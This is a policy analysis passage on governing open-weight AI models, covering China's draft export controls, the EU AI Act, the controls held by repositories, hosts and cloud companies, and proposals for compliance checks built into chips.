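On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of banned and restricted exports. The notice from China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) says that 23 of them concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that 14 of the 40 would be banned from export. These 14 include the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or central government functions. The ministry also wants to ban the export of technology for generating malicious code with AI, according to JRJ's *Commerce Ministry Responds on Plan to Add AI to Export Catalogue* (2026). The ministry describes the revision as routine and says that it wants to prevent technology from getting out of control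 or spreading improperly.

The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, so K3 should be exempt. It is less clear how the draft would treat an unpublished model. If the model contains a listed technology, that technology is not public until the developer uploads the weights, and the upload itself might count as an export. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which suggests that officials expect at least some open releases to need a licence.

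AsiaOne also reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but does not cover foreigners' use of them through a hosted service. Intentionally or not, this favours the kind of access that a developer can monitor.

The ministry accepted comments until 15 November. In the meantime, companies have to register before exporting any listed technology, including by licensing it for use abroad. Moonshot still published K3.1 Pro within weeks of the announcement. It is not publicly known whether the model contained any listed technology or whether Moonshot registered it.

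### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, but it does not require any developer to get permission before publishing a model. Under its original timetable, the European Commission could start enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026, and developers had until August 2027 to make older models comply.

The Act normally requires a developer to document its model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. It waives the first two duties if the weights are public and the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model. K3 may not qualify, because its licence sets conditions for some hosts.

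The waiver does not apply to models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when a model took more than 10^25 operations to train (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). The Commission's guidelines use a lower figure, 10^23, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks they find. They must also track and report serious incidents, which is difficult once they have published the weights.

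Models small enough to run on a laptop mostly fall below the higher threshold. The Act also does little to regulate people who modify models. According to Gomes, only a significant modification makes someone responsible as a provider, and removing a model's refusals takes far too little computing to count as significant. A person who removes a model's refusals and posts the result may therefore have no duties as its provider, although other laws could apply to what they do with it.

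| | United States | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | Voluntary test for some closed models; open weights reportedly exempt | Officials can intervene; the draft would ban or restrict exports of some technologies | Duties on testing and risk for the most powerful models |
| After publication | Outside export controls | Draft exempts technology already public | Developer's duties continue, but it cannot recall copies |
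| Status | Framework unpublished | Draft, with registration required since 16 October 2026 | Duties apply since 2 August 2025 |

### Controls that remain after publication

MacCarthy argues that a ban on a dangerous open model would be enforceable. Most people would get it from a repository such as Hugging Face or run it on machines rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. Some criminals would still find a copy, but MacCarthy points out that governments ban guns and child abuse images despite the same problem.

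| Who acts | What they can see | How a user avoids them |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | Uploaded files, accounts and downloads | Gets a copy elsewhere |
| Inference provider | Prompts, outputs and customers | Changes provider or runs the model privately |
| Cloud company renting out machines | Customer, payment and computing used, but usually not prompts | Uses a front company, a foreign cloud or private hardware |
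| Maker or licensor of chips with built-in checks | Amount and type of computing, depending on the design | Uses older or uncontrolled chips |

Repositories can remove a model quickly but would struggle to find every modified version. Cheung and Wang report that Hugging Face has more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen. Spending an hour on each would take one reviewer about 50 working years. A repository could more realistically search for copies of a few banned models and act on reports about the rest. It could also check who is downloading. However, another article on Just Security argues that such checks would end open access, and that controls on open models would be porous anyway. The article recommends choosing how to release each model according to its risks.

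Inference providers can see the most about how people use open-weight models. A government could require them to filter requests and keep records for the most capable models. It would not need to find every provider itself, because developers are starting to make agreements with them. Webster notes that Alibaba, like Moonshot, now wants a share of outside providers' revenue from its largest open models, and will need to know who those providers are to collect it.

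China has unusually well-developed rules for AI services hosted within its borders, and they cover political censorship and monitoring, which is an uncomfortable precedent. If hosts keep records to catch fraudsters, a government can also force them to hand over a dissident's conversations, so a law of this kind needs strict limits on what hosts keep and who may demand those records.

A cloud company that rents out a bare machine knows much less about what its customers are doing than an inference provider does. It could check a customer's identity and notice an unusually large job, but it normally can't tell whether the customer is writing advertisements or phishing emails. The Biden administration proposed making American cloud companies report certain foreign customers, but the rule never took effect. The November 2026 chip rule requires checks on customers, but these are meant to find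 Chinese companies behind large orders, not to detect misuse.

### Checks inside the chips

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, would rather control the hardware than the weights. A proposal called FlexHEG would enclose an AI chip in a tamper-resistant case with a second processor that checks whether the chip follows agreed rules. The second processor could confirm, for instance, that a model was trained with less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing anything else about the model. Chips that never connect to the internet could run on a licence that expires, and slow down or stop if the owner did not renew it.

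Gomes proposes three initial rules. Chips would keep a signed record of any training run above a set size. The most capable models would run only on approved hardware that prevents unauthorised copying. Chips would also lose some functions unless they regularly confirmed that they were complying with the rules.

None of these would stop most of the misuse in the earlier cases. Removing a model's refusals would take far less computing than any sensible threshold for recording a training run. A chip that only measures computing also can't detect whether a model is writing a love letter or a romance scam. The second rule might limit the spread of a very dangerous model, but it is hard to reconcile with open weights, which are published so that people can copy a model and run it where they like.

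Many existing chips will also keep working for years without such checks. Gomes compares this to the phase-out of leaded petrol, in which governments set stricter standards for new production and waited for the old stock to disappear. This approach could work for future models too large for old chips, but it is less promising for models that already run on a gaming computer, because their users have no reason to upgrade.

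Some protected hardware exists, but most of it uses ordinary processors. In one study, models ran about 12 times slower on these than on graphics chips. Only a few companies, chiefly Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, make the most advanced chips. Governments would have few companies to persuade, but the plan would fail without their cooperation.

### Whether restriction backfires

Gomes mainly argues that restricting open weights without offering an alternative may reduce what governments can see more than it reduces the risk. Users would turn to unofficial copies, foreign cloud services, or providers outside Western regulation. Poorer countries would lose the most. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the graphics chips needed for AI. Other countries can often run a capable AI system of their own only by using an existing open-weight model.

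The evidence that use would move out of sight is indirect. Gomes cites chip smuggling, which shows that companies evade hardware controls, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned. But those were public AI tools, many of them presumably closed services that keep records, and the employees were hiding their use from their employers, not from the AI companies.

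A locally run model is also already about as hard to monitor as it could be. If a developer kept its next model closed, some people who would have run it privately would instead use a hosted service, where the provider could monitor them. Others would keep using older open models. Restrictions would make users harder to monitor only if they also drove people away from hosts and repositories that now cooperate with the authorities. A broad ban could well do that, because a business that used to rent a model from an American host might move to a less scrupulous one abroad. MacCarthy's comparison with the dark web supports both sides of the argument. Driving a model underground would put off ordinary users, but offenders on the forums that trade abuse-image models are already there.

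The strongest reply to Gomes is that a government that delays a release can still allow it later, but it cannot recall weights once they are published. Gu Lingyun of Peking University raised the same worry at the Supreme People's Court roundtable.

Gomes's argument is therefore strongest for models that people have already downloaded, since restricting them would mainly inconvenience those who obey the law. It is much weaker against delaying the few models that could help someone cause a catastrophe, as long as the tests are public enough for developers to challenge and the government does not use them to protect established companies. The American framework is secret and does not cover open weights, so it neither gives developers public tests to challenge nor delays the release of dangerous open models.

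### When the government is the user

These controls depend on a government wanting to prevent misuse, so they offer little protection when the police or the army use the model. China's export list covers what leaves the country and doesn't regulate what provincial police install on their own servers. The proposed ban on exporting AI agents for defence and central government functions would let the Chinese state go on using them at home. Cheung and Wang write that Chinese government and military users who hold the weights can run models offline and train them on classified data, and that no foreign provider can cut them off.

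Other countries have limited influence over how Chinese police use open-weight models, because Chinese hosts answer to the same state as the police and Huawei's chips offer an alternative to American ones. Checks built into chips would work only if the Chinese government agreed to buy such chips and let outsiders verify them. The EU's AI Act limits police use of AI in Europe, but it exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes and does not bind police in China.
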